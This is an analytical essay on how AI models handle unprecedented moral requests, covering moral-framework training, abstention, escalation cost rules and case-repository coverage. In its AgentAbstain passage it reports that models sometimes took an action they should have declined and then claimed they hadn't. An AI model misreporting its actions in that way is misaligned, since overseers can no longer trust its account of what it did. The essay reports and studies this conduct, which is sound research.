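Another approach is to give the model a moral outlook and rely on it to apply that outlook to situations it has never seen. An and Du (2026) tested this in *MoralReason* with 680 short dilemmas from an earlier collection, chosen because human annotators had disagreed about them. Each dilemma has two possible actions. In one dilemma, the choice is whether to kill a wounded, helpless enemy soldier who will soon be able to fight again.

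An and Du used three moral frameworks. The right action is the one that produces the most good under utilitarianism, the one that fulfills one's duties under deontology, and the one a person of good character would take under virtue ethics. Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned through each dilemma under each framework and picked an action. For the soldier, it chose to kill him under utilitarianism and to spare him under the other two. An and Du then kept the 171 dilemmas on which the frameworks led to different actions, using 119 for training and 50 for testing.

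The researchers trained a separate copy of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, for each framework. A response scored 3 points for choosing the framework's action, -1 for choosing the other action and -3 for an unclear choice. It could also gain up to 2 points for using words typical of the framework. The test prompt didn't mention any framework, so the model had to rely on its trained disposition.

An and Du report an alignment score between 0 and 1 for each framework, with the three scores adding up to 1:

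| Framework | Before training | Best score after training for that framework |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 0.207 | 0.964 |
| Deontology | 0.207 | 0.657 |
| Virtue ethics | 0.586 | no improvement |

The utilitarian score looks almost perfect, but it isn't the share of dilemmas on which the model made the utilitarian choice. An and Du start from a raw score s for each framework, which here is roughly the share of choices that agree with it, and convert the raw scores with a formula that exaggerates differences:

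score(f) = exp(s_f / τ) / Σ exp(s_g / τ), summed over all three frameworks g

The exaggeration grows as τ gets smaller. If τ is 0.1 and a model agrees with utilitarianism on 80% of the dilemmas and with each of the other frameworks on 40%, the formula gives utilitarianism a score of 0.96. (The percentages can add up to more than 100 because two frameworks often favour the same action.) This example is invented, but it shows that a score like An and Du's could come from a model that disagrees with utilitarianism on one dilemma in five.

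The scores are also somewhat inflated because An and Du took the best score each model reached on the test dilemmas during training. This matters most for deontology, where the score peaked halfway through training and then fell. The virtue ethics score only got worse with training. An and Du think the training was ineffective because the model already leaned towards virtue ethics, but a score of 0.586 left plenty of room for improvement.

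It is harder to say whether the utilitarian model learned utilitarianism. According to An and Du's statistics, the utilitarian label favoured the first of the two actions in 58.5% of the dilemmas and the virtue label did so in 71.5%, and the correlation between the labels was 0.658. These figures imply that both labels favoured the first action in about 56.5% of the dilemmas, only the utilitarian label did in 2%, and only the virtue label did in 15%. When the labels disagreed, the utilitarian label therefore favoured the second action nearly nine times out of ten.

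In the examples that An and Du quote, the first action is also the more restrained one: sparing the soldier, refusing to assist a suicide, or continuing to shout commands at an armed abuser instead of shooting. A model that had only learned to prefer the second option, or the more drastic one, would therefore look much like a utilitarian on this test. The researchers could rule out a preference for the second position by shuffling the options, but to rule out a preference for drastic action, they would need dilemmas in which restraint does the most good.

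The test dilemmas were new to the model, but they came from the same collection as the training dilemmas and had the same format, so a shortcut that worked in training would also work in the test. It might not work for the mother's chatbot, where it isn't clear which option is the drastic one. An and Du show that training can shift a small model's moral choices on dilemmas it hasn't seen, but their results don't establish that the model will apply a framework's reasoning to a new kind of situation.

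Dispositions can also spread further than developers intend. Caputo cites evidence that training a model to behave badly in one narrow area made it behave badly in others. If dispositions work this way, a model will bring something from its training to an unprecedented request, but it will be hard to know what. He also argues that models tend to reproduce the majority view in their training text and neglect minority views. A family whose religion or culture has its own view of speaking with the dead might get an answer that reflects other people's customs, and have no rule or precedent to cite if they object.

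### When the code is silent

A written code can tell a model what to do when none of its rules applies, and a code that doesn't mention such cases may still imply an answer. Jin and colleagues' long code, which they adapted from the first version of OpenAI's Model Spec (2024), contains objectives, firm rules, defaults and style guidelines. One default is to assume that the user has good intentions. Together with the instruction to comply unless a request violates a rule, this means that the model should comply with requests that no rule covers.

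The mother's chatbot doesn't fit any of the code's 12 categories well. The nearest is disinformation and defamation, which covers spreading false or misleading information. A family that tells a boy he is chatting with his mother is arguably doing that, but the code's examples are about propaganda, libel and forgery. Under Hart's account, the request falls in the fringe of the rule. If the model decides that the category doesn't apply, it must help. If it decides that the category does apply, it must refuse in one sentence, and can't take the obvious middle course of suggesting that the family tell the boy the truth.

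Anthropic's 2023 constitution drew on sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and, according to Caputo, gave all its principles the same rank. An unforeseen request can easily bring two of them into conflict. In the case of the mother's chatbot, respect for a family's wishes conflicts with honesty towards a child. Caputo recommends adding principles about how to weigh the others, including protection for minorities. This would help with such conflicts, although the new principles would have open texture too. Both companies have since revised these documents, so the versions discussed here don't describe how current models learn to handle such requests.

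Caputo also proposes writing rules and judging cases together. People would choose a principle such as fairness, a language model would produce situations where the principle's meaning is uncertain, and people would decide whether it applies and explain why. If people who started from different principles reached the same verdict, the system could use that verdict as a fixed point for later decisions. This would link principles to facts in the way McLaren found useful, and do so before a user needs the links. But it would help only with situations the language model produces, and Hart's point about ignorance of the future applies to any person or model that writes the examples.

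Until people have judged such a situation, builders can test how consistent their fallback is. Companies usually add some randomness to a model's choice of words, so two families who send the same request may get different answers. A precedent limits this variation because both requests retrieve the same stored verdict. Without one, the builders can send the request for the mother's chatbot 50 times with the rules in the prompt and 50 times without. If adding the rules changes the answers, the model is relying on the rules rather than on its trained judgment. If it helps in 27 runs and refuses in 23 under the same conditions, it has no settled judgment to fall back on.

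## Abstaining or asking a person

If the assistant would help 27 families with the mother's chatbot and refuse 23, it has no good reason to give any of them a verdict. It can abstain by giving no verdict, ask the user for more facts, or escalate by passing the request to a person for a verdict. Each response addresses a different problem and has its own drawbacks.

### Which gap each response can close

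A dog has a prescription for 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram, and her owner asks how much to give her. The answer depends on the dog's weight, so the assistant should ask for it. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a large test of whether language models abstain when they should, separates such questions from those that would have no agreed answer even if the user added more details.

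The mother's chatbot belongs with the second kind. The request is an open case because no stored case shows whether the family's agreement outweighs the listener's ignorance. The assistant could ask how close the boy was to his mother or how long he would use the chatbot. The answers might help whoever eventually decides, but they wouldn't tell the assistant which consideration matters more. An answer helps the assistant only if it changes the situation. For example, if the sibling replies that the family will tell the boy after all, the grandfather's poem becomes a precedent that forces the assistant to help. The open question would remain unsettled, and it will come up again with the next family that wants to keep the secret.

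Escalating an open case to a person can settle it because the person can weigh the factors. It can also reveal a factor that the repository's vocabulary lacks, provided the person reads the request itself and not just the factors the system extracted from it. Abstention alone does neither and only keeps the system from giving a verdict it can't support.

When a fact is missing, the assistant should say which one. *Abstain-R1* (2026) describes a model trained to refuse unanswerable questions and explain what information is missing. In one example, ordinary models fill in the unstated details of a medical question and choose a diagnosis, while the trained model points out the gap. Knowing when to ask is harder in a conversation, where users reveal what they want bit by bit. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) tests probes, which are small classifiers used to detect missing information from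 a model's internal activity. Probes trained on single questions failed on conversations. Even on single questions, they did worse than a one-line instruction in the prompt.

### Chow's rule

In 1957 C. K. Chow, who worked on machines that recognize characters, asked when such a machine should decline to name a character. His rule is to decline if the probability of the most likely answer is below a threshold. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive the threshold from costs for a language model that can pass its decision to a person. Let p be the probability that the system's verdict is right, W the cost of a wrong verdict and L the cost of a review. Answering costs (1 − p) × W on average and escalating costs L, so the system should escalate if

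1 − p > L / W

If a wrong verdict counts as a loss of 10 and a review as a loss of 2, the system should ask a person to review the case when its chance of error is above 0.2. The average loss from answering is 1 when the chance of error is 0.1 and 4 when it is 0.4, compared with 2 for a review.

This calculation assumes that the reviewer is always right. If the reviewer errs with probability r, escalating costs L + r × W, and the condition becomes

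1 − p > L / W + r

If the reviewer errs one time in ten, the expected loss from escalating is 2 + 1 = 3, so the cut-off rises to 0.3. If the reviewer errs three times in ten, it rises to 0.5. With only two possible verdicts, a system that knows its own probabilities never has more than a 0.5 chance of being wrong, because it would switch to the other verdict, so escalating to this second reviewer is never worthwhile. Reviewers could easily be this unreliable on situations that nobody has judged before.

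The calculation also needs a definition of "wrong", because in an open case neither verdict contradicts the precedents. One workable definition is that a verdict is wrong if it differs from what the people the repository represents would settle on after thinking it over. Under this definition, a thoughtful reviewer whose views are unusual can still give a wrong verdict.

One mistake may also be worse than the other. Suppose the penalty is 10 for wrongly helping, 4 for wrongly refusing, and 2 for escalating to a reviewer who is always right. The system should help if the probability that refusing is right is below 0.2, refuse if it is above 0.5, and escalate in between. If both mistakes have a penalty of 10, it should escalate between 0.2 and 0.8.

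*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the system only needs to know which side of each cut-off the probability falls on, not its exact value. But DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju show that a biased estimate shifts the cut-off by the size of the bias. If the system overrates its chance of being right by 0.15, it will keep answering until its true chance of error reaches 0.35. At that point, an answer costs 3.5 on average, while a faultless review would cost 2.

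### How many requests to answer

A system that answers more requests usually makes more mistakes. The table shows this trade-off for the 200 invented held-out cases used earlier to set a similarity cut-off. It uses the same penalties as before, 10 for a wrong verdict and 2 for a review.

| The system answers if the nearest case scores | Answered | Wrong answers | Escalated | Total cost, faultless reviewer | Total cost, reviewer errs one time in ten |
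|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 or more | 50 | 2 | 150 | 320 | 470 |
| 0.80 or more | 120 | 9 | 80 | 250 | 330 |
| 0.70 or more | 170 | 19 | 30 | 250 | 280 |
| Anything | 200 | 31 | 0 | 310 | 310 |

With a faultless reviewer, cut-offs of 0.80 and 0.70 cost the same because they differ only in the 50 cases scoring from 0.70 to 0.79, where the nearest case is wrong exactly 20% of the time. With the fallible reviewer, 0.70 is clearly better.

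The first escalations remove the most errors per case. Passing the 30 least similar cases to a person removes 12 of the system's errors, passing on the next 50 removes 10, and passing on the next 70 removes only 7. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) credits Chow with describing this trade-off between escalations and errors in 1970, and finds the same diminishing returns. The most cautious approach is to have a person decide every case. Rauch intends ProEthica to work this way, helping engineers with ethical decisions without replacing their judgment.

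All the error rates in the table come from cases that people had already judged. If the mother's chatbot scored 0.85 against the memorial film, the system would estimate a 10% chance of error, because the nearest case was wrong for 7 of the 70 held-out cases in that range. But those 70 cases may not involve imitating the dead, so the estimate may not apply.

### Why a statistical guarantee weakens

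Conformal prediction is a way to get a guaranteed error rate from a model whose probabilities may be unreliable. It starts with a score for how badly a verdict fits a situation. The builders take n judged cases that the model hasn't seen, called calibration cases, and compute the score of the correct verdict in each. They sort these scores from smallest to largest and use the k-th as a limit, where

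k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

and α is the failure rate they will accept. With 199 calibration cases and an α of 0.1, the limit is the 180th score.

For a new request, the system keeps every verdict whose score is within the limit. If exactly one remains, it gives that verdict. If both remain, or neither does, it abstains or asks a person. The verdicts it keeps will include the right one at least 90% of the time, however poor the model is, but more than 10% of the answers it gives can still be wrong. For example, if the system keeps both verdicts for half of all requests, the right one is always among them, so all the failures fall in the other half, where the error rate could be 20%.

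The guarantee holds only if the new request and the calibration cases are exchangeable, which roughly means that they could all have been drawn at random from the same pool. A request of a kind missing from the calibration cases breaks this assumption, and the failure rate for such requests could be anything. Even if the calibration cases include a few of that kind, the guarantee covers only the average across all requests. If four requests in 100 concern replicas of dead relatives, the system could fail on all four and still be right 90% of the time overall. Statisticians can correct for a change in the mix of requests by giving some calibration cases more weight, but only if those cases include some of the new kind.

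### Whether language models abstain when they should

Builders could also let the language model decide when to abstain. Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions, some of them moral dilemmas. The models did fairly well on questions whose answers nobody knows, but struggled when the question lacked context or rested on a false premise. Larger models were hardly better. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. They often expressed doubt in those steps but then gave a definite answer. A prompt describing when to abstain helped. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones.

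*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 newer models on 263 pairs of tasks that the models carried out with software tools. The two tasks in each pair differ in a single detail, and the model should complete one and decline the other. Models that always act or always decline score zero. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs. On average, the models correctly handled 80.6% of the tasks they should complete and 59.1% of those they should decline, and being good at completing tasks did not make a model good at declining them. The models did worst when the evidence conflicted, getting both tasks right in only 28% of pairs. In 2.6% of the runs where they should have declined, they took the action and then claimed they hadn't.

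The closest parallel to an open case comes from Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*. They gave four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, lists of preferences and asked questions, only some of which the lists settled. If someone prefers a to b and b to c, it follows that they prefer a to c. If no such chain connects two items, the lists don't settle which one the person prefers. Applying the reason model similarly involves checking whether stored priorities settle a new comparison.

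The models did much worse on unsettled questions than on settled ones. The gap was smallest when an item was missing from a list, and largest when nothing was missing but the information still didn't determine an answer. When asked to compare two bundles, all four models nearly always favoured the one with the single most preferred item, even if the other had 20 items. They rarely mentioned that this was an assumption. Adding an explicit "not enough information" option helped Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Claude then chose it even for some questions that had an answer. Checking whether a case is unsettled is mechanical when builders have a list of factors, so they should use an ordinary program for it rather than rely on the model to notice.

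Models also rarely decline to choose in moral dilemmas, even where people do. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) asked nine models which of two patients should receive a kidney. People often chose to flip a coin when they had that option, but the models rarely did. Replacing the coin with "I need more information" made little difference. The researchers then trained four smaller models on 3,960 human decisions. These models learned to choose the coin, but mostly not when people did. More than 60% of their coin flips came where the person had chosen a patient, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped.

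A coin flip still decides who gets the kidney, while escalating leaves that decision to a person. A model that rejects the coin flip might still be willing to escalate, so builders would have to test escalation separately.

### Training a model to hold back

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also measured how accurate a model's predictions had to be before it acted on them more often than it escalated. They used four everyday tasks, such as approving loans and moderating comments, and told the models how accurate their predictions were likely to be. GPT-5-mini usually acted once the accuracy was above about 53%, but GPT-5-nano, from the same family, waited until about 91%. A builder who switched between them could greatly change the reviewers' workload without meaning to.

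Training can correct this. The researchers trained a small Qwen model to read the stated accuracy, work out the expected cost of acting and compare it with the cost of escalating. The trained model chose correctly almost every time, even on a task it hadn't trained on. Without the stated accuracy, it made up a figure and chose correctly about 84% of the time. The training taught it to apply Chow's rule, but somebody still had to supply the probability, which nobody has for a request without a precedent.

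Another approach is to reward abstention. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) give a model 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and c, an amount in between, for abstaining. A model that maximizes its expected points should abstain whenever its chance of being right is below c, so a c of 0.8 corresponds to the cut-off of 0.2 worked out above. Standard training with these rewards can fail badly. In a maze task where the agent could head for the goal or retreat to a safe square, one standard method produced an agent that always retreated, for every c of 0.3 or more that they tried. An agent that almost never tries for the goal gets little signal that trying might score higher.

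Arora and colleagues fixed this with a training objective that keeps that signal strong. On AIME, a set of hard competition math problems, their most cautious model's error rate fell from 79.1% to 8.9%, while its share of right answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points. The cautious model therefore abstained on at least 73% of the problems, and at least a third of the answers it gave were wrong. A model that followed the 0.2 cut-off exactly would be wrong in at most a fifth of its answers, although the new objective doesn't aim for exactly that cut-off.

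A program can check the answers to mathematics problems. To train a model in the same way on moral requests, builders would need human verdicts as the answers, and an open case has none yet. They could at most train the model on judged cases and hope that its caution carries over to open ones.

### The person who receives the request

The rule above used the same reviewer error rate for every request. Learning to defer, a branch of machine learning, instead trains a system to predict whether it or the person is more likely to be right about each request. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) distinguishes this approach from plain abstention by its explicit model of how well the human expert performs. In terms of Chow's rule, r becomes an estimate that varies with the request. This is useful if the builders have records of how reviewers did on similar requests. When a request has no close precedent,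 the system has to extrapolate the reviewer's reliability as well as its own.

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a system in which escalated questions wait in a queue until a person answers them. The system learns only from these answers, so confident mistakes on questions it handles alone go undetected. Builders could reduce this problem by sending reviewers a small random sample of the verdicts the system was confident about.

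People also judge a case differently depending on the other cases in their queue. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) showed that common methods for choosing which cases to send to a person select a disproportionate share of rare types. With a target of sending about 10% of all chest X-rays to a person, the methods sent between 38% and 48% of those from the rare class. The researchers then had 226 people each sort 150 galaxy images into smooth and non-smooth. People whose queue was mostly one type were less accurate on that type than people with a balanced queue. Pesenti and colleagues suspect that participants expected a mix and began to doubt themselves after a long run of the same answer.

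Something similar could happen with moral requests. A reviewer who has refused nine requests in a row for replicas of dead relatives might approve the tenth because so many refusals seem excessive. Mixing in requests that people have already settled would vary the queue and let the builders estimate the reviewer's error rate. But the galaxy images had known answers, and the researchers had removed those on which earlier annotators disagreed too much, so the size of the effect on moral questions is unknown.

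The reviewer needs some information about the case, but not too much guidance. Pesenti and colleagues cite earlier work in which people who saw a model's prediction drifted towards it, and a criticism that people who see no prediction have to resolve the hardest cases without help. A reasonable compromise is to show the reviewer the request, the nearest cases and the comparison those cases leave open, but not the system's draft verdict.

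### The objection that abstaining is also a verdict

A critic can object that a system can't avoid deciding. If the assistant says it can't judge the mother's chatbot, the family doesn't get the chatbot, just as if the assistant had refused. That may spare the boy a deception or deprive him of a comfort, and the assistant is partly responsible either way.

The case repository of Feng and colleagues supports this objection. The five stock responses that people rate are:

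- a warning that the request may violate the content policy
- a refusal that sends the user to a professional
- a general answer without specific facts
- a detailed answer with facts
- a follow-up question

Refusing or asking a question can be right or wrong, like any other response. A system that does either because it has no precedent for a situation may also have no precedent for refusing or asking in that situation.

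If the system needs a precedent for asking about a precedent, it could face an endless regress. Builders can stop this because the decision to wait depends on much the same questions across topics: whether the delay does harm, whether anyone could undo the help later, and whether the user has somewhere else to turn. People can answer these questions for familiar requests and store verdicts such as "ask first" or "wait for a person". The case of the mother's chatbot may then have precedents for waiting, even though it has none for helping or refusing. A few days' delay would probably do the family little harm, whereas the boy can't forget months of conversations with an imitation of his mother.

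In other situations, the outcome may be settled before a reviewer answers. Suppose a nurse asks an assistant to speak in the voice of a dying man's absent son because the man keeps calling for him. If a review takes two days, the man may die first. Chow's rule can include the delay as a cost. If the delay adds a cost of 3, and the reviewer still errs one time in ten, the cut-off rises from 0.3 to 0.6. With two possible verdicts, the more likely one has at most a 0.5 chance of being wrong, so the assistant should decide at once and choose the verdict with the lower expected cost.

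Abstaining does need a justification, as the objection says, but it need not mean refusing. An assistant can tell the family that nobody has judged a request like theirs, that a person will look at it, and that in the meantime it can help them collect stories about the mother for the boy. A bare refusal gives the family the false impression that somebody has considered their request and rejected it.

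### When the first verdict becomes a precedent

Once a reviewer has decided, the system can store the request and verdict as a case. If the system follows the nearest case, the first verdict stored in an empty region of the repository will apply to every later request in that region, so one person's decision could determine the outcome for thousands of families.

Suppose 60% of the people whose views the repository should reflect would, after careful thought, help with the mother's chatbot. A single reviewer chosen at random would have a 40% chance of refusing, and if they did, the system would keep refusing. The obvious safeguard is to ask several reviewers and follow the majority. The table shows how likely the panel's verdict is to go against the view of most people in the larger group.

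| Share of people who agree with the majority view | One reviewer | Three | Five | Twenty-five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 3% | 1% | almost 0% |
| 60% | 40% | 35% | 32% | 15% |

A small panel works well when people largely agree, because the majority can outvote an unusual reviewer. It helps little when people are divided, as they may well be on a new moral question. Storing the votes with the verdict would at least show that a 3–2 decision is a weak precedent. Adding reviewers also makes each decision more expensive, and it doesn't correct a mistake that most people would make.

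A recorded reason limits how widely a verdict applies only if the reviewer chooses it carefully. Suppose the reviewer decides to help with the mother's chatbot and records the family's agreement as the reason. That agreement now outranks imitation and the listener's ignorance combined. Another family then agrees to have the software imitate an uncle and phone the grandmother as a prank, without her knowing that a machine is talking. The new precedent forces the assistant to help, although nobody had pranks in mind. If the reviewer had recorded the family's agreement and the boy's comfort together as the reason, the precedent would not decide the prank case, because the prank comforts nobody. It is therefore safer to record everything that counted in favour of a first verdict as part of its reason.

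The third safeguard is to make the verdict provisional. The system stores it but keeps escalating similar requests until, say, five independent reviews have reached the same result. The later reviewers shouldn't see the first verdict, because they might follow it. Repeated escalation adds reviewers over time and shows them several families' circumstances, while a panel judging a single request sees only one family's. An unfamiliarity test based on the fifth-nearest case has a similar effect, but it stops working if a language model fills the region around the first case with variants that all inherit its verdict.

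Provisional status requires more reviews, and families with the same request may get different answers while it lasts. That is unfair to some, but a wrong verdict applied consistently would be worse for more people. The builders could combine provisional status with the other safeguards by starting with one reviewer and a broad reason, and calling a panel only if the next reviewers disagree. This protects later families better than the first one, because if five reviews eventually go against the chatbot, the boy may already have been talking to it for months.

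## Measuring what a repository covers

Reviewers learn of a gap in a repository only after a family has run into it. To plan ahead, builders need to estimate coverage, the share of future situations that the stored cases can settle. This is difficult mainly because nobody knows in advance what requests will come in.

### Why the number of cases is a poor guide

In *Remembering To Forget*, Smyth and Keane tested a program that valued houses. Its initial 50 cases were enough to solve all 160 test problems. The program then worked through those problems and stored new cases, up to a limit of 75. After that, it had to delete a case before it could store another. Its final repository could solve 86% of the problems when it deleted cases at random, and 80% when it deleted the cases that saved the least time. Both final repositories were larger than the original but solved fewer problems, because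 the program had deleted cases that no other case could replace.

Many cases can also be redundant. In *Remembering Why to Remember*, Leake and Wilson (2000) started with 1,000 route-planning cases and applied three methods that remove cases while trying to preserve the range of problems the planner can solve. The methods kept 204, 262 and 284 cases. The extra cases added little coverage, although the planner needed somewhat more work per route with the smallest set.

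### Coverage sets and reachability sets

Smyth and McKenna (2000), in *An Efficient and Effective Procedure for Updating a Competence Model*, measure what each case contributes. A case's coverage set contains the problems it can solve, and a problem's reachability set contains the cases that can solve it. Since nobody can list every future problem, they let the stored cases stand in for future ones. For a repository C:

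CoverageSet(c) = {c′ in C : c solves c′}

ReachabilitySet(c) = {c′ in C : c′ solves c}

In their experiments, one case solves another if the two are similar enough. A moral repository needs a stricter test, since similar requests can have opposite verdicts. One option is to count a case c as solving another case c′ only if c alone would force the verdict on c′ under the reason model.

The table applies this test to five invented cases. It uses the same factors as before: the family agrees (h1), the purpose is comfort (h2), the software imitates a real person (d1), and the listener doesn't know a machine is involved (d2).

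| Case | Factors | Verdict and reason | Coverage set | Reachability set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Grandfather's poem | h1, d1 | Help, h1 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2 |
| 2. Lighthouse keeper's audio guide | h1, d1 | Help, h1 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2 |
| 3. Mother's chatbot, and the boy knows | h1, h2, d1 | Help, h1 with h2 | 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 4. Volunteer's messages to lonely people | h2, d2 | Decline, d2 | 4, 5 | 4 |
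| 5. Secretly synthetic calls to pensioners in a radio presenter's voice | h2, d1, d2 | Decline, d1 with d2 | 5 | 4, 5 |

The poem still forces the assistant to help in case 3, but case 3 doesn't solve the poem, because case 3's recorded reason includes comfort, which the poem lacks.

Smyth and Keane would call case 4, the volunteer's messages, pivotal because no other case solves it. Cases 3 and 5 are auxiliary, so the builders could delete them without losing coverage. They could also delete either the poem or the audio guide, but not both. The poem and the volunteer's messages therefore cover as much as all five cases together.

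To compare cases, Smyth and McKenna give each one a relative coverage score. Every problem is worth one point, which the cases that solve it share equally:

RelativeCoverage(c) = Σ 1 / |ReachabilitySet(c′)|, over all c′ in CoverageSet(c)

The volunteer's messages score 1 + 1/2 = 1.5, the highest in the repository. The poem and the audio guide score 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/3 = 1.33 each, because they cover the same cases. Case 5 scores 0.5 and case 3 scores 0.33.

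### Why novelty breaks the assumption

These scores are useful only if the stored cases resemble future requests. Smyth and McKenna assume they do, arguing that case-based reasoning would otherwise be the wrong method for the task. This assumption is reasonable for a mature house-valuation program, but it doesn't help builders find out whether their repository is good enough. A repository containing only parking disputes could look complete by this measure, because its cases would cover one another and topics with no stored cases don't enter the calculation.

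In the five-case example, the original request for the mother's chatbot, where the boy doesn't know, is missing in this way. None of the five cases solves it, but every coverage set and score would be the same if the request had never been made.

Leake and Wilson (1999) use the term problem-distribution regularity for the tendency of new problems to resemble stored ones. They warn that this regularity can fail when a system's users, tasks or surroundings change. Schack (2023), in *Case-Base Maintenance Beyond Case Deletion*, gives the example of a software support system whose stored cases become less useful after an upgrade because new features bring new bugs.

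The assumption can also be wrong from the start. Feng and colleagues took many of their seed questions from a Reddit forum, and people who post there may not ask the same things as people who consult a chatbot in private.

Builders can reduce the problem by scoring the repository against cases outside it. In *Less is Better*, Marquer, Badra and colleagues define the competence of a set of cases relative to a separate reference set with known outcomes. They also find that some stored cases lower competence. Coverage sets can't show this, because under Smyth and McKenna's definitions adding a case never makes another problem unsolvable. For a moral repository, the best reference set would be real requests that people have judged but the system has not yet stored.

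### Three ways to estimate coverage early

Leake and Wilson (2011), in *How Many Cases Do You Need?*, compared ways to estimate coverage while a repository is still growing. (This is Mark Wilson, not the David Wilson of the earlier papers.) They used four public data sets, in which the task was to detect advertisements among web images, classify particles, predict people's income level, or predict whether consumers would find a car acceptable. They tested three kinds of estimate:

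- The representativeness estimate follows Smyth and McKenna's approach. It puts cases that share coverage into groups and adds up a coverage value for each group, based on its size and how similar its members are.
- Leave-one-out testing hides one stored case, checks whether the others give the right answer, and repeats this for all the cases or a sample of them.
- Random sampling draws made-up problems from the whole space of possible problems and counts the share that have a stored case close enough to them. Nobody needs to know the right answers.

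The representativeness estimate rose almost in a straight line as cases were added, although real accuracy levelled off. The estimate isn't meant to be a percentage, but its steady rise would still mislead a builder deciding when to stop adding cases, much as a simple count of cases would. On the advertisement and particle data, leave-one-out testing and random sampling both tracked real accuracy closely after a slow start. On the income and car data, leave-one-out testing with all the cases was more accurate than random sampling.

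Leake and Wilson then tried to predict how many cases a system would eventually need by fitting a curve to the estimates:

f(x) = c × (1 − (x + b)^(−p))

Here x is the number of cases, c is the level at which the curve flattens out, and b and p control how quickly it approaches that level. If c is 0.9, b is 1 and p is 0.5, coverage is 0.9 × (1 − 1/10), or 81%, with 99 cases and 0.9 × (1 − 1/20), or 85.5%, with 399. Having about four times as many cases adds only 4.5 percentage points, and no number of cases would bring coverage above 90%. To exceed that limit, the builders would have to change something else, such as how the system adapts old answers.

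The table shows how wrong the predictions were after 120 cases. The errors are percentages of the final number of cases in the experiment.

| Data set | Leave-one-out, up to 50 tests | Leave-one-out, all cases | Random sampling, 50 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisements | no prediction | 19% | 15% |
| Particles | no prediction | 27% | 2% |
| Income | 5% | 13% | 10% |
| Cars | 1,038% | 15% | 18% |

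At this point, random sampling did better than full leave-one-out testing on three of the four data sets. Leake and Wilson found that its average error on this task was higher, but it could often produce a prediction when the other methods couldn't fit a curve.

Random sampling can find gaps without needing the stored cases to be typical, but it is hard to apply to moral requests. A program can generate a random car by picking a price, a number of doors and a safety rating, but there is no comparable way to generate a random moral request. Many random combinations of factors would make no sense or describe something nobody would ask about. A language model could write the requests, but they would reflect what that model tends to write.

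The experiment also provides little evidence about novelty. Leake and Wilson split each data set at random, so the test problems came from the same pool as the stored ones.

### Counting combinations of factors

If a repository has a list of factors, a program can check whether the stored cases force a verdict for each combination. Four factors give 2^4, or 16, combinations. Seven of these have either no factors or only factors that favour the same verdict, so there is nothing to weigh. The other nine have factors on both sides. The five cases in the example settle four of those nine, and the original request for the mother's chatbot is one of the five left open.

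The same count can show how much a new verdict would add. If reviewers help with the original chatbot because the family agrees, the repository will settle eight of the nine combinations. It will settle only six if they record the agreement and the comfort together as their reason, because that precedent is narrower.

Listing every combination of factors becomes impractical when there are many of them. CATO, a program for trade secret law that followed HYPO, uses 26 factors, 13 for each side (Bench-Capon, 2021, *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions*). These allow 2^26, or about 67 million, situations. With so many possible situations, a lawyer can nearly always find some factor that distinguishes a new dispute from a precedent.

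Bench-Capon proposes settling each issue separately. To win a trade secret case, a plaintiff must show that the information was a trade secret and that the defendant misappropriated it. Each question breaks down into smaller ones, such as whether the information was valuable and whether the plaintiff kept it secret. No question in his analysis depends on more than five factors or sub-questions, so each has at most 2^5, or 32, combinations. Whether the plaintiff took enough care with outsiders has only four combinations, because it depends on whether the plaintiff told them the secret and whether it restricted what they could do with it. One of the four is impossible, since a company can't restrict a disclosure it never made. Bench-Capon concludes that fewer than 150 precedents would settle every question, even under the result model.

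This approach can settle the trade secret dispute in which the defendant had bribed an employee, even though two whole precedents left it open. The earlier case about deception shows that security measures can outweigh disclosure to outsiders. The remaining problem is that anyone could reverse-engineer the product. Bench-Capon uses another precedent, *Mason v. Jack Daniel Distillery*, in which a drinks recipe counted as a trade secret although others could easily copy it. As a whole case, *Mason* doesn't control the new dispute, because it involved a breach of confidence and no bribery, but that difference doesn't affect whether the information was valuable. Nobody disputes that bribery is an improper way to get a secret, so the plaintiff wins.

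### Whether the saving carries over to ethics

Suppose a moral repository has 20 binary factors, which allow 1,048,576 combinations. If the factors divide neatly into five yes-or-no questions with four factors each, each question has 16 combinations, for a total of 80. Combining the five answers adds 2^5, or 32, which makes 112.

For this to work, factors that belong to different questions must not affect each other's weight. This is doubtful in ethics. Consent and deception look like separate questions, but a family's agreement might excuse deceiving the boy for an afternoon but not for a year. Bench-Capon describes the same problem in law, using the question of whether someone has moved abroad for tax purposes. In his example, 36 months away with 60% of income earned abroad was enough in one decision, but 48 months with only 20% was not enough in another. He replaces the two features with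 a single factor, whether the person earned enough abroad given how long they were away. A moral repository could use a factor such as "the deception is small compared with the comfort", but people would have to judge many examples before anyone knew when it applied.

There must also be a way to combine the answers. Trade secret law requires the plaintiff to win on both main questions, but there is no agreed rule for a request that passes on consent and comfort and fails on honesty. People can still judge the combinations of answers directly, as in the 112 above, as long as the number of questions stays small.

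Each factor must also be either present or absent, but Bench-Capon points out that the legal test includes the extent of secrecy measures and the amount of money spent. A question with five factors would have 243 combinations (3^5) instead of 32 if each factor had three levels. Comfort, deception and harm all come in degrees, so builders would need to use only a few levels for each.

Finally, the repository must record a verdict on each question. Someone who only marks a request "help" hasn't shown whether they thought the family's consent was valid or whether they excused the deception.

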